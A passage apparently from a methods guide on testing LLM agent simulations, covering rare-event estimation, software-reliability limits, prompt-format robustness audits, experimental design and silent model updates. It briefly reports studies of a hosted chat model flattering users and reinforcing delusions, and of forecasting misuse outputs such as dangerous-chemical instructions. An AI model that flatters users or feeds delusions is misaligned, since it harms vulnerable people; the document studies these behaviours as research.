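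In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied a form of splitting to models they could reach only through a provider. They generated short prompts from random numbers and measured the length of the answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the longest 10% of answers to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 492 tokens. Two more stages, each keeping the longest 10%, raised the threshold to 1,022 and then 2,243 tokens. About 23% of the prompts in the last stage produced at least 6,000 tokens, so the estimated rate of such answers was 0.1³ × 0.23, or about 2 in 10,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of ordinary samples would have produced fewer than one such answer on average.

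That rate applies only to these artificial prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate of answers with at least 20,000 tokens fell from 30.5% to 1.8% when the researchers used a different model to construct the prompts. They compared their method with ordinary sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but they do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

### Extrapolating from near misses

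A team can also estimate the chance of a rare outcome by measuring how close its runs come to it and extending the pattern. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the town's food store falls below 30 units in 100 runs, below 20 in ten and below 10 in one. Each further drop of ten units is ten times rarer, so if the pattern holds, the store would run out in about one run in 10,000.

This forecast fails if the agents behave differently when food is very scarce. If they start to fight once the store falls below 10 units, and the fighting destroys the town, the true collapse rate is about one in 1,000. The data would contain little evidence of this, because only one run went that low.

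Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment would be to produce an undesired output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They measured this probability for each test prompt and fitted a straight line to the ten highest values, on a scale where the highest values from many distributions should in theory fall on a line. They then extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

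The method underestimated the probability in 34% of all forecasts of the worst misuse prompt. It assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. The researchers checked the method only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

The studies that propose these methods for language models do not test them on a society of interacting agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations but leave the experiments to future work. *SCARCE* (2026) considers a fleet of users, some hostile, but the users do not respond to one another. For a simulated town, splitting looks the most practical, because it works with hosted models and the simulator already records every agent's state. Before relying on it, a team should check it on an outcome common enough to estimate from ordinary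 runs.

### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The target is reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But it is hard to show that software meets it.

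Suppose a program has run for T hours without failure, and its assessors knew nothing about its reliability beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the probability that it will survive another t hours as

T / (T + t)

When t equals T, this probability is one half. A clean test therefore gives only even odds that an equally long period after it will also be clean. To have even odds of surviving a billion hours, you would need a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, a town with 300 clean runs has about even odds of another 300 clean runs.

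Assessors usually know something about the failure rate before testing, and in Bayesian statistics they can express it as a prior, a probability distribution for that rate. But if the prior is strong, the conclusion can come mostly from the prior rather than the runs. To claim with 95% probability that the collapse rate is below one in a thousand after only 299 clean runs, a team would need a prior equivalent to about another 2,700 clean runs. With that prior, the team would already have been 95% sure before the first run that the rate was below 1.1 in a thousand.

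Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the risk of assuming too much. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. If a team could justify this belief about its town, it would need 173 runs without a failure to be at least 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. Without the prior, it would need 299.

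The same belief would not help with a limit of one in a thousand. In the least favourable case, the remaining 20% of the probability lies just above that limit, where clean runs are almost as likely as they are just below it. No number of clean runs would then raise the guaranteed confidence above 80%, so the evidence from outside the test has to be strong enough for the specific claim.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that evidence from other sources can bring substantial advantages, because road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical about how much such evidence can add when the failure rate is very low. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the assessors started with no knowledge of the method, the probability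 that the next system succeeds is only 11/12, or about 92%. A formal proof applies to a description of the system, and that description may not match the system's actual surroundings.

Backup systems also help less than they seem to, because inputs that are difficult for one program are often difficult for another. Suppose a second language model monitors the town, and each model fails in 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, both will fail in one case in 10,000, but independence is unlikely if the models were trained on similar data.

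Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which made it more important to ask whether the test program and its failure detector were trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

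Their 1993 paper also suggests designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. British nuclear guidelines at the time barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. A designer could similarly add a few lines of ordinary code that give every agent in the town a minimum daily ration. Engineers can check that code much more thoroughly than the behaviour of ten language models, but it protects only against collapses caused by hunger.

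## Varying prompts and settings as well as seeds

The collapse rates and upper bounds calculated so far apply to a town with one set of prompts and rules. A simulation's specification is the full set of choices that define it apart from chance, such as the wording of the prompts, the format of the agents' memories, the turn order and the temperature. If a team runs model A's town 300 times with one specification, it learns the collapse rate for that specification quite precisely. Another team might write the same instructions as a bulleted list and find a very different rate. More seeds cannot reveal this difference because every run uses the same prompt, so for a claim that covers many possible prompts, the 300 runs are a sample of only one.

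### One persona in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two agents decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets none. Both agents have the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran each version 30 times.

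GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was written as bullet points than when it was written as a paragraph. With DeepSeek V3.2, the gap was about 1 point.

The same team's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports GPT-5.2 cooperation rates of 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. A team that happened to choose the paragraph would report almost complete cooperation, with a standard error of at most about 2.5 points because no run can have a cooperation rate above 100%. Running another 30 seeds would make the 98% estimate more precise but would not show that the list produces a rate of 23%.

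The effect of a format also depends on the model. These are the changes in cooperation, in percentage points, compared with the paragraph:

| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

A team that compared only the paragraph and the table would conclude that format hardly matters for GPT-5.2. The three texts differ slightly because the list and the table have a separate line telling the agent to stay strategic and competitive. This line alone can't explain GPT-5.2's drop in cooperation with the list, because agents given the table cooperated 97% of the time.

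Testing one agent alone would not have predicted these results. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 play against a simple program that always cooperates, so an agent earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points a round more than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so agents with the table must have defected practically every time while the others cooperated. Yet two agents with the table almost always cooperated with each other. Interaction may not be the only reason for the change, because the prompts also differed. Agents in the paired game were told that the other player was a model with the same kind of prompt, while agents facing the program were told that their opponent followed an unknown fixed policy.

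Other changes had smaller effects on pairs of GPT-5.2 agents. Describing the choice in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised cooperation by 19 points. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds moved it by at most 6 points.

### Matching the audit to the claim

Dependence on the specification is not always a flaw. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation could post, repost, reply or stay silent for 15 rounds. They measured the share of reposts and replies that went to agents on the same side. With GPT-5.2, this share was 46% when the starting network had few links between like-minded agents, and 54% when it had moderately more. If an echo chamber means that most interactions stay within one side, one formed only in the network with more of these links.

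Real social networks also differ in how closely like-minded people are connected, so this result helps define where the claim holds. In the follow-up, switching GPT-5.2's user profiles from bullets to prose lowered the same-side share by 5 points, though there is no obvious reason for an echo chamber to depend on profile formatting. The agents took the same type of action 99.7% of the time under both formats, but they addressed the other side more often with prose profiles.

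Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims need more thorough audits, which test whether a result holds when the specification changes. An exploratory study, which only suggests an idea for further work, should at least show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs tests that vary the agents' descriptions and memory, the rules of interaction and the environment. Claims that could guide policy need the most thorough audits, especially when the simulation is open-ended or the stakes are high.

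Before the runs, the researchers state the claim, list the changes they will test and decide how to judge whether the claim still holds. They could require an effect in the same direction, or one whose size stays within a set tolerance. After the runs, they classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. Under this scheme, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is sensitive to implementation.

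The tolerance matters because a non-significant result does not rule out an effect, and a significant effect may not replicate. In the May paper, increasing the number of visible posts from five to ten raised the same-side share by 2.6 points with GPT-5.2, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October follow-up, more frequent activity had a significant effect, raising the share by 3.2 points, while more posts raised it by only 0.6, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.5 that excludes the May estimate. Both papers used 30 runs per condition. Chance could explain some of the disagreement, but something other than the seeds may also have changed between the two sets of runs.

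### Eight versions of a naming game

A second team applied this kind of test to a well-known result about social conventions. The original study, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. In its simplest version, 24 agents play a game with two names, Q and M. At each step, the program picks two agents at random and each chooses a name. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five interactions, but the whole population eventually settles on one name.

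Agents with no history chose the two names about equally often. For example, Llama 3.1 picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 first choices. But M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It should win about half the runs if populations are as neutral as individual agents. The Claude result is weaker evidence of a population-level bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

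Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to the way agents respond to their memories. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a name that had worked and switched after a failure. After two failures, their choice depended on the names involved. An agent that had tried M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had tried Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulate as agents meet. The researchers also found a collective bias in Llama 3 with two other prompt styles. The choice of letters mattered too. X beat Y in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24 of 40, which is consistent with no bias.

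In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the two-name game to find out how much its results depend on details that another team could easily get wrong. They ran a baseline and seven versions that each changed one choice, with 20 seeds per version.

| Version | Share of runs won by M | 95% interval | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 | 16.1 |
| Memory written as a narrative | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.66 | 15.6 |
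| Memory written as structured data | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.52 | 17.6 |
| Oldest memory first | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.66 | 19.9 |
| Score covers the whole game | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 | 14.9 |
| Every agent has a partner in each round | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.74 | 19.4 |
| Random name after an unreadable answer | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 | 15.3 |
| Model addressed as a player | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 5.3 |

The last version tells the model that it is playing the game, whereas the original study's prompt treats it as an outside observer of two other players. With this change, M won all 20 runs and the population converged three times faster. The difference from the baseline has a p-value of about 0.00001 and remains significant after correction for seven comparisons. An implementer could make this mistake without noticing, and none of the 28 published simulations that Downes and colleagues reviewed fully specifies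 its main model call.

Twenty seeds were too few to distinguish the other versions from one another, or any of them from a fair coin. The largest difference from the baseline was 0.35 versus 0.55 (p = 0.34), and detecting a true difference that large with 80% power would take about 96 runs per version. The results therefore don't rule out an effect of memory format or pairing method. There is better reason to expect no effect from unreadable answers, which made up only 0.4% of all answers.

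The experiment shows that one sentence of instruction can decide the outcome in this version of the game. It does not directly test the original finding, because Downes and colleagues used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a higher temperature and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer instead of six. In their baseline prompt, they asked which name Player 1 will choose, rather than which name Player 1 should choose, as in the original. With this new baseline, agents with no history already picked M 68% of the time, whereas individuals in the original study were neutral.

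### Dividing runs between specifications and seeds

A team with a fixed number of runs has to decide how many specifications to try and how many seeds to give each. Suppose that the average result under each specification differs from the overall average by an offset with variance σ²ₛ, and that runs of the same specification vary around its average with variance σ²ᵣ. If the team tries P specifications with R seeds each, the average of all its runs has variance

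σ²ₛ/P + σ²ᵣ/(PR)

This is the earlier formula for runs and agents, with specifications in place of runs and runs in place of agents. Adding seeds reduces only the second term. With both variances equal to 1 and 30 runs in total, the possible divisions compare as follows:

| Specifications × seeds | Calculation | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 30 | 1 + 1/30 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 10 × 3 | 1/10 + 1/30 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
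| 30 × 1 | 1/30 + 1/30 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Even with a million seeds, a single specification would leave a variance of 1. The team couldn't detect this from its 30 runs, because those runs vary only through σ²ᵣ. It would calculate a standard error of √(1/30), or 0.18, when the true figure is more than five times as large.

Suppose model A's town collapses in 20% of runs on average across reasonable prompts, but the rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A team that makes 39 runs with one prompt would typically calculate a standard error of about 6 points, but the standard error is about 16 points if the team uses the result to estimate the average rate across prompts. Using 13 prompts with three seeds each would reduce that to about 7 points with the same number of runs.

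Ye and colleagues answer the objection that audits are too demanding by pointing out that exploratory claims need only light audits and that researchers can focus on the choices most likely to affect the claim. The formula also helps answer the objection, because spreading 30 planned runs over ten prompts requires no additional runs, though finding out which individual choice causes a difference can take many more runs.

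Thirty specifications with one seed each give the most precise average, but they don't show why results differ. In the example, the 30 results would have a variance of about 2, which could come from the prompts, chance or any mixture of the two. The team should look for the wording that matters if the variance comes from the prompts, but if it all comes from chance, the prompts are interchangeable and only more runs will help.

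Running each specification with several seeds separates the two sources of variance. With ten specifications and three seeds each, the variance among runs of the same specification estimates σ²ᵣ. The variance among the ten specification averages estimates σ²ₛ + σ²ᵣ/3, so subtracting a third of the first estimate gives an estimate of σ²ₛ. This method needs at least two seeds per specification. A design with 15 specifications and two seeds each would have a variance of 0.10.

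Writing and checking a new specification also takes effort. If preparing one costs as much as c runs, the most efficient number of seeds per specification is

R = √(c × σ²ᵣ/σ²ₛ)

If preparing a specification costs as much as four runs, and the run-to-run variance equals the variance between specifications, this gives two seeds per specification. If the run-to-run variance is nine times the variance between specifications, it gives six.

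A comparison of two models should use the same combinations of prompt and settings for both. A prompt that makes every town more fragile then raises both collapse rates, and much of its effect cancels out of the difference. The remaining variation in the difference shows whether model B's town is worse under nearly every prompt or only under a few.

### Choosing the combinations

The team first lists every choice that someone rebuilding the simulation would have to make, then separates the choices that define the question from those that should not matter. In the ten-agent town, the food supply and the ability to steal are part of the question, so a study that varies them should report each setting separately. The layout of the persona, the order of memories in the prompt and the agents' names should not matter, so the team can vary them and average over the results.

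The number of combinations grows quickly. Six choices with two options each already give 2⁶ = 64 specifications. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) concludes that exhaustive sweeps are infeasible, given the cost of model calls and the need for repeated runs.

A full factorial design runs every combination of the choices being tested. It is practical when there are only a few choices, and it shows whether the effect of one depends on another. *EO-Agents* (2026) uses this design for a research pipeline in which one agent filters ideas, another writes hypotheses and a third judges them. Either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 can fill each role, which gives eight combinations, and the researchers can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each role.

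A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset. With three choices in the town, four of the eight combinations are enough to include every pair of options once:

| Specification | Persona | Memories | Agents' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paragraph | Newest first | Letters |
| 2 | Paragraph | Oldest first | Ordinary names |
| 3 | Bullets | Newest first | Ordinary names |
| 4 | Bullets | Oldest first | Letters |

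To estimate the effect of the persona, the team compares specifications 1 and 2 with 3 and 4. The other two choices are balanced in this comparison, so their separate effects cancel. However, testing fewer combinations leaves some ambiguity. Suppose towns collapse more often only when bullets and newest-first memories occur together. Specification 3 has this combination but also has ordinary names, so the names would appear to cause some of the collapses.

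Such combined effects can occur, as the results for GPT-5.2 and its opponents show. Testing a larger fraction of the combinations reduces the problem. For six choices with two options each, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to separate the effect of each choice from the combined effects of pairs, but eight are not.

Downes and colleagues changed one choice at a time, which makes each result easy to interpret but uses the runs less efficiently than changing several at once. They made 160 runs, but each comparison sets only 20 against 20. They also note that they did not test interactions between the choices. If the five choices other than the player instruction had two options each, a balanced set of eight specifications with 20 seeds each would compare 80 runs with 80 for every choice. The power to detect a difference between 35% and 55% would rise from about 24% to about 72%, as long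 as the effects of the choices add up. The player instruction would have to be left out of this design, because it made M win every time and would hide the effects of the other choices.

A balanced subset can also help when a study mixes several models in one society. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) divides the personas in its three-model runs into three groups. For each seed, it uses three of the six possible assignments of models to groups, rotating them so that every model plays every group over the whole study. This prevents differences between personas from being mistaken for differences between models.

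### Who decides which specifications are reasonable?

An average over specifications depends on which ones the researchers include, and they cannot make that choice on statistical grounds alone. In the naming game, the seven versions that treat the model as an observer have rates between 0.30 and 0.55. These rates vary less than expected from chance alone, so the estimate of σ²ₛ is zero. Adding the version that treats the model as a player raises the estimate to about 0.04, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Downes and colleagues do not consider that version a defensible reading of the original paper, but someone studying how conventions form among language models in general might find it the more natural setup.

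Researchers must also judge which choices define the question and which should not matter. In their audit, Ye and colleagues treat the number of posts an agent sees as irrelevant to the claim about echo chambers, although they also describe exposure to posts as central to echo-chamber models. If changing that number changes the result, one researcher could call the effect an artefact of the program and another could call it a finding about social media.

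A team could exploit this freedom by testing ten nearly identical prompts and claiming that its result is robust. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend alternatives that span a meaningful range. Teams can also guard against this by fixing the list of specifications before the runs, asking people outside the team to write some of the prompts, and publishing the result for each specification separately. Readers can then leave out any specifications they find unreasonable and recalculate the average.

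Choosing a single specification is also a judgement about what to include, so the objection applies to it too, and it gives readers no alternatives to compare. A single specification is the right choice when the claim is only about that specification. A company that will deploy the town with a fixed prompt needs the collapse rate for that prompt, and should use its runs to vary the seed. If customers can edit the prompt, the company needs to know how their edits change the rate.

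### Why models are better treated as separate cases

In principle, a team could use the same formula to treat models as another random source of variation, averaging over several and estimating how much they differ. This works less well for models than for prompts, because a team can write as many prompts as it needs, but there are only a few leading models, many of them trained on similar data. An estimate of variance from four models is also no more precise than one from a four-run pilot, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

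An average across models can also hide an effect that is present in every one of them. In the echo-chamber follow-up, writing the profiles in prose instead of bullets changed the same-side share by −5.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2, +1.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −2.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and +7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. All four changes were statistically significant, but their average is only +0.2 points because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

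Anyone deploying agents has to choose particular models, so results for each model are more useful than an average. For example, a study can report that a town collapsed more often under one rule with three of the four models tested, and name the exception. Ye and colleagues ask for evidence from several model families before anyone generalizes about language-model agents. Even then, the evidence covers only the models in the study, and a new model could differ from them as much as DeepSeek V3.2 differed from GPT-5.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

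## Handling changes of model version

A study of one model can end up covering several versions of it, because providers keep changing the models they host. A snapshot is one fixed version, identified by an exact version name or by its weights, the numbers that training produces.

In a silent update, the provider changes the system behind a model name but keeps the name. It may replace the model, or change the model's hidden instructions, the software that runs it or its numerical precision. Some names, such as those ending in "latest", are meant to move to new versions. If a silent update happens while a condition is being run, some of the runs use the old system and the rest use the new one, with no error message. A later team that gets a different result cannot tell whether the first result was due to chance or the model has since changed.

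Retirement means the provider stops offering a snapshot. A team that has not finished its runs cannot complete them with that snapshot. If the weights are not public, nobody can repeat the study exactly, however well the team documented it.

When a newer model version replaces an older one, a team in the middle of a study has to finish on the old version while it is still available or start again on the new one. A later team that repeats the study on the new version tests whether the finding carries over to a different model, so a different result does not show that the original was wrong.

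### Changes behind an unchanged name

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites the rates at which the answers differed, 2.8% and 7.0%. The March and June versions were publicly identified as different, so the comparison is evidence about changes between successive versions, not about silent updates.

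Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for silent updates to hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the probabilities moved far more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider.

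That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at a constant rate, a three-month study has about a 19% chance of including at least one. A single long run can also include one. For Akkil and colleagues' simulation, which ran for 15 days of real time, the chance would be about 3.5% per endpoint.

Rates differ widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so publicly available weights do not guarantee that a model stays the same when another company runs it.

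No provider confirmed any of the changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new software. It also misses small changes, and some of the changes it detects may be harmless. At one endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models. They scored negative behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and positive ones, such as pushing back. In August 2025, the model offered as gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By early October, the ratio under the same name had reversed.

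The August data came from an earlier project, so differences in procedure could explain part of the reversal. But chatgpt-4o-latest had similar results in both sets of tests, which makes a real change in the other model more likely.

Using an exact version name offers more protection, but not complete protection. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared June and August answers from a model with a fixed version name. One component of the bias halved, while another did not change. The paper concludes that a model's behavior can change even when its weights do not, because users have no setting that holds the provider's serving software constant.

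Researchers can also blame a silent update too quickly. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) studied an agent that learns which style of answer a judge prefers. The judge was a dated GPT-4o snapshot, accessed through a proxy service. Preferences learned on one kind of task affected the agent's behaviour on another in all eight May runs, but the measured effect was exactly zero in all eight June runs. Liu calls a silent update the only plausible explanation.

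However, when Liu repeated the experiment in late June through a different intermediary, under the same snapshot name, the effect returned in all five runs. If a model update had removed the effect, the update must have been reversed within weeks or have affected only one route to the model. A simpler explanation could be a fault in the first proxy service or in how the program read its replies. An effect of exactly zero in every run also suggests a fault, because the agent chooses its style of answer partly at random.

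### When a successor takes over

Behavior can change so much between openly different model versions that results from an older version are a poor guide to a newer one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 two-player games. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3.

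Evidence about whole populations is scarcer. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated a 2025 experiment on newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and turned them into short programs. Each simulated population had twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes. The simulation repeatedly replaced one agent with a copy of another, favouring higher-scoring agents when choosing which to copy, until all twelve had the same attitude.

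The table gives the percentage of populations that ended up entirely aggressive under the basic prompt. "Errors" means that each intended move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Starting population | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, no errors | 4 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Equal numbers, errors | 15 | 24 | 16 | 14 |
| Mostly aggressive, no errors | 36 | 12 | 66 | 22 |
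| Mostly aggressive, errors | 41 | 60 | 59 | 52 |

The newer Claude model produced fewer aggressive populations than its predecessor in games without errors, but more in games with errors. A team that tested only error-free games would have concluded that the upgrade made populations less aggressive.

The comparison is less precise than it looks. Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 populations per condition for the newer models, but all 500 used the same 75 strategies, so the runs don't measure how much the result would change if the model wrote a new set. The figures for the older models come from the 2025 paper, which does not report their sampling error. Once Zúñiga Bolívar allowed for that sampling error, an apparent improvement in how well Claude's cooperative populations withstood errors was no longer statistically significant.

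Zúñiga Bolívar also notes that *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models led to worse outcomes for society. That study used much larger populations and a different rule for how strategies spread, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

The agents in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment are fixed programs that never talk. Comparisons of successive model versions are hard to find for societies whose agents remember their conversations. In the closest study, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) replicated a simulation in which five agents share a fishing lake for twelve months. They reran several of the original models and again found that large models could keep the lake stocked, while smaller ones failed without extra guidance.

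Curvo and colleagues made only three runs per setup in their replication, too few to rule out frequent collapses. Software also goes out of date, as models do. Before they could run the original program, they had to repair it because it relied on outdated code libraries.

A new model version can also change a town's results without making different decisions. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript where the task required Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. A harness that accepts only the name of an action may be unable to read a wrapped answer. The agent would then do nothing and could run out of energy, so a formatting problem would raise the collapse rate. A team that changes versions should therefore compare the share of unreadable answers before it compares collapse rates.

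### When version and condition change together

A change of model version does the most damage when it coincides with the change the experiment is meant to test. This happened in one part of Zheng and colleagues' study of whether conversation shifts agents' answers to a personality questionnaire. For the model they label DeepSeek-V3, the runs with conversation used the provider's model name deepseek-chat, while the matching runs without conversation, which the team added later, used deepseek-v4-flash.

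The difference between the two groups is therefore the effect of conversation plus any effect of the version, and no analysis of these runs can separate them. The measured difference was +0.29 in one scenario and −0.04 in the other. In later tests, answers shifted by 0.39 to 4.15 without any conversation, depending on the model and scenario, so a change of version could easily create or hide a difference this small.

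Zheng and colleagues disclose the mismatch in a footnote and an appendix. They say they did not record the exact versions and do not treat the comparison as a verified test of a single version. They still include the DeepSeek-V3 comparison in a summary of five additional models, all of which had a positive average difference. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, the chance of five positives would be 1/32 (0.031). Without DeepSeek-V3, the chance of four positives would be 1/16 (0.063), so the summary is significant at the 5% level only if DeepSeek-V3 is included.

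In the team's later runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, conversation raised the shift by 1.65 and 1.29 in the two scenarios, with p = 0.0008 in both. These runs provide much stronger evidence that conversation affects a DeepSeek model, but they cannot resolve the problem with the earlier comparison because they used a different model. The researchers acknowledge that these runs also used a rolling name, so the provider could have changed the model between runs. The study's main result does not have this problem because it comes from Qwen3-122B-FP8, which the team ran on its own server.

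### Safeguards and their costs

A team can pin the snapshot at no extra cost per call by requesting an exact dated version instead of a rolling name. The provider can still retire the snapshot or change its serving software, so the team should also save the date of every call and any version information in the reply. Some providers return a value called system_fingerprint, and *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) treats changes in it as a possible sign that the service has switched models.

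Running an open-weight model on its own machines gives a team the most control. The team can keep the weights indefinitely, but it also has to record the serving software, GPU type and numerical precision (the number of bits used for each weight and calculation). Zheng and colleagues had not fully recorded the precision or software versions for their earlier runs. This approach also requires hardware and engineering time, and the team cannot use it to study leading models whose weights are private.

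Interleaving conditions protects a comparison even when nobody notices a model update. Suppose a team makes 20 runs with stealing allowed and 20 with it disabled, and stealing has no effect on whether a society collapses. Halfway through the 40 runs, an update raises the collapse rate from 20% to 50%. If the team finishes one condition before starting the other, it should expect 4 collapses in the first and 10 in the second, and could easily attribute the difference to stealing. Alternating the conditions would give an expected 7 collapses in each.

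Interleaving adds no model calls, but both conditions must be ready at the start. If a reviewer later asks for a new control condition, the team should also repeat some runs of the original condition alongside it. Interleaving protects only the difference between conditions. The 35% average collapse rate in this example mixes runs from both model versions, so it doesn't describe either one.

A team can check for a model update by repeating a small fixed set of test prompts throughout the study. In the ten-agent town, one prompt could describe a hungry neighbour and ask whether the agent shares its food. If the agent shares 70% of the time, 200 repetitions at each check are enough to detect a change of about 13 percentage points with 80% power. Those repetitions take about 5% as many calls as an average run in Zhang and colleagues' community.

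Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the unchanged model to learn how much they differ by chance. When a check finds no change, the team should report how large a change it could have missed. Separate results for each kind of question are safer than a combined score. In Kaplan's preliminary tests of models he had deliberately altered, the combined score across seven types of behaviour did not change, even though the scores for some individual types did.

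Test prompts can miss a change completely if they are run with different settings from the agents. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A check should therefore use the same reasoning setting as the agents. Even then, a shift too small to detect in single answers could grow as the agents interact.

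Chauvin and colleagues' one-token test is a useful supplement. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the model marketplace OpenRouter returned the probabilities the test requires.

### Overlapping runs on the old and new versions

Before a model snapshot becomes unavailable, a team can run the old and new versions side by side with the same harness and prompts. Suppose the simulated town collapses in 6 of 10 runs on the old version and 3 of 10 on the new one. These results don't establish that the update halved the collapse rate, because a difference this size could be due to run-to-run variance.

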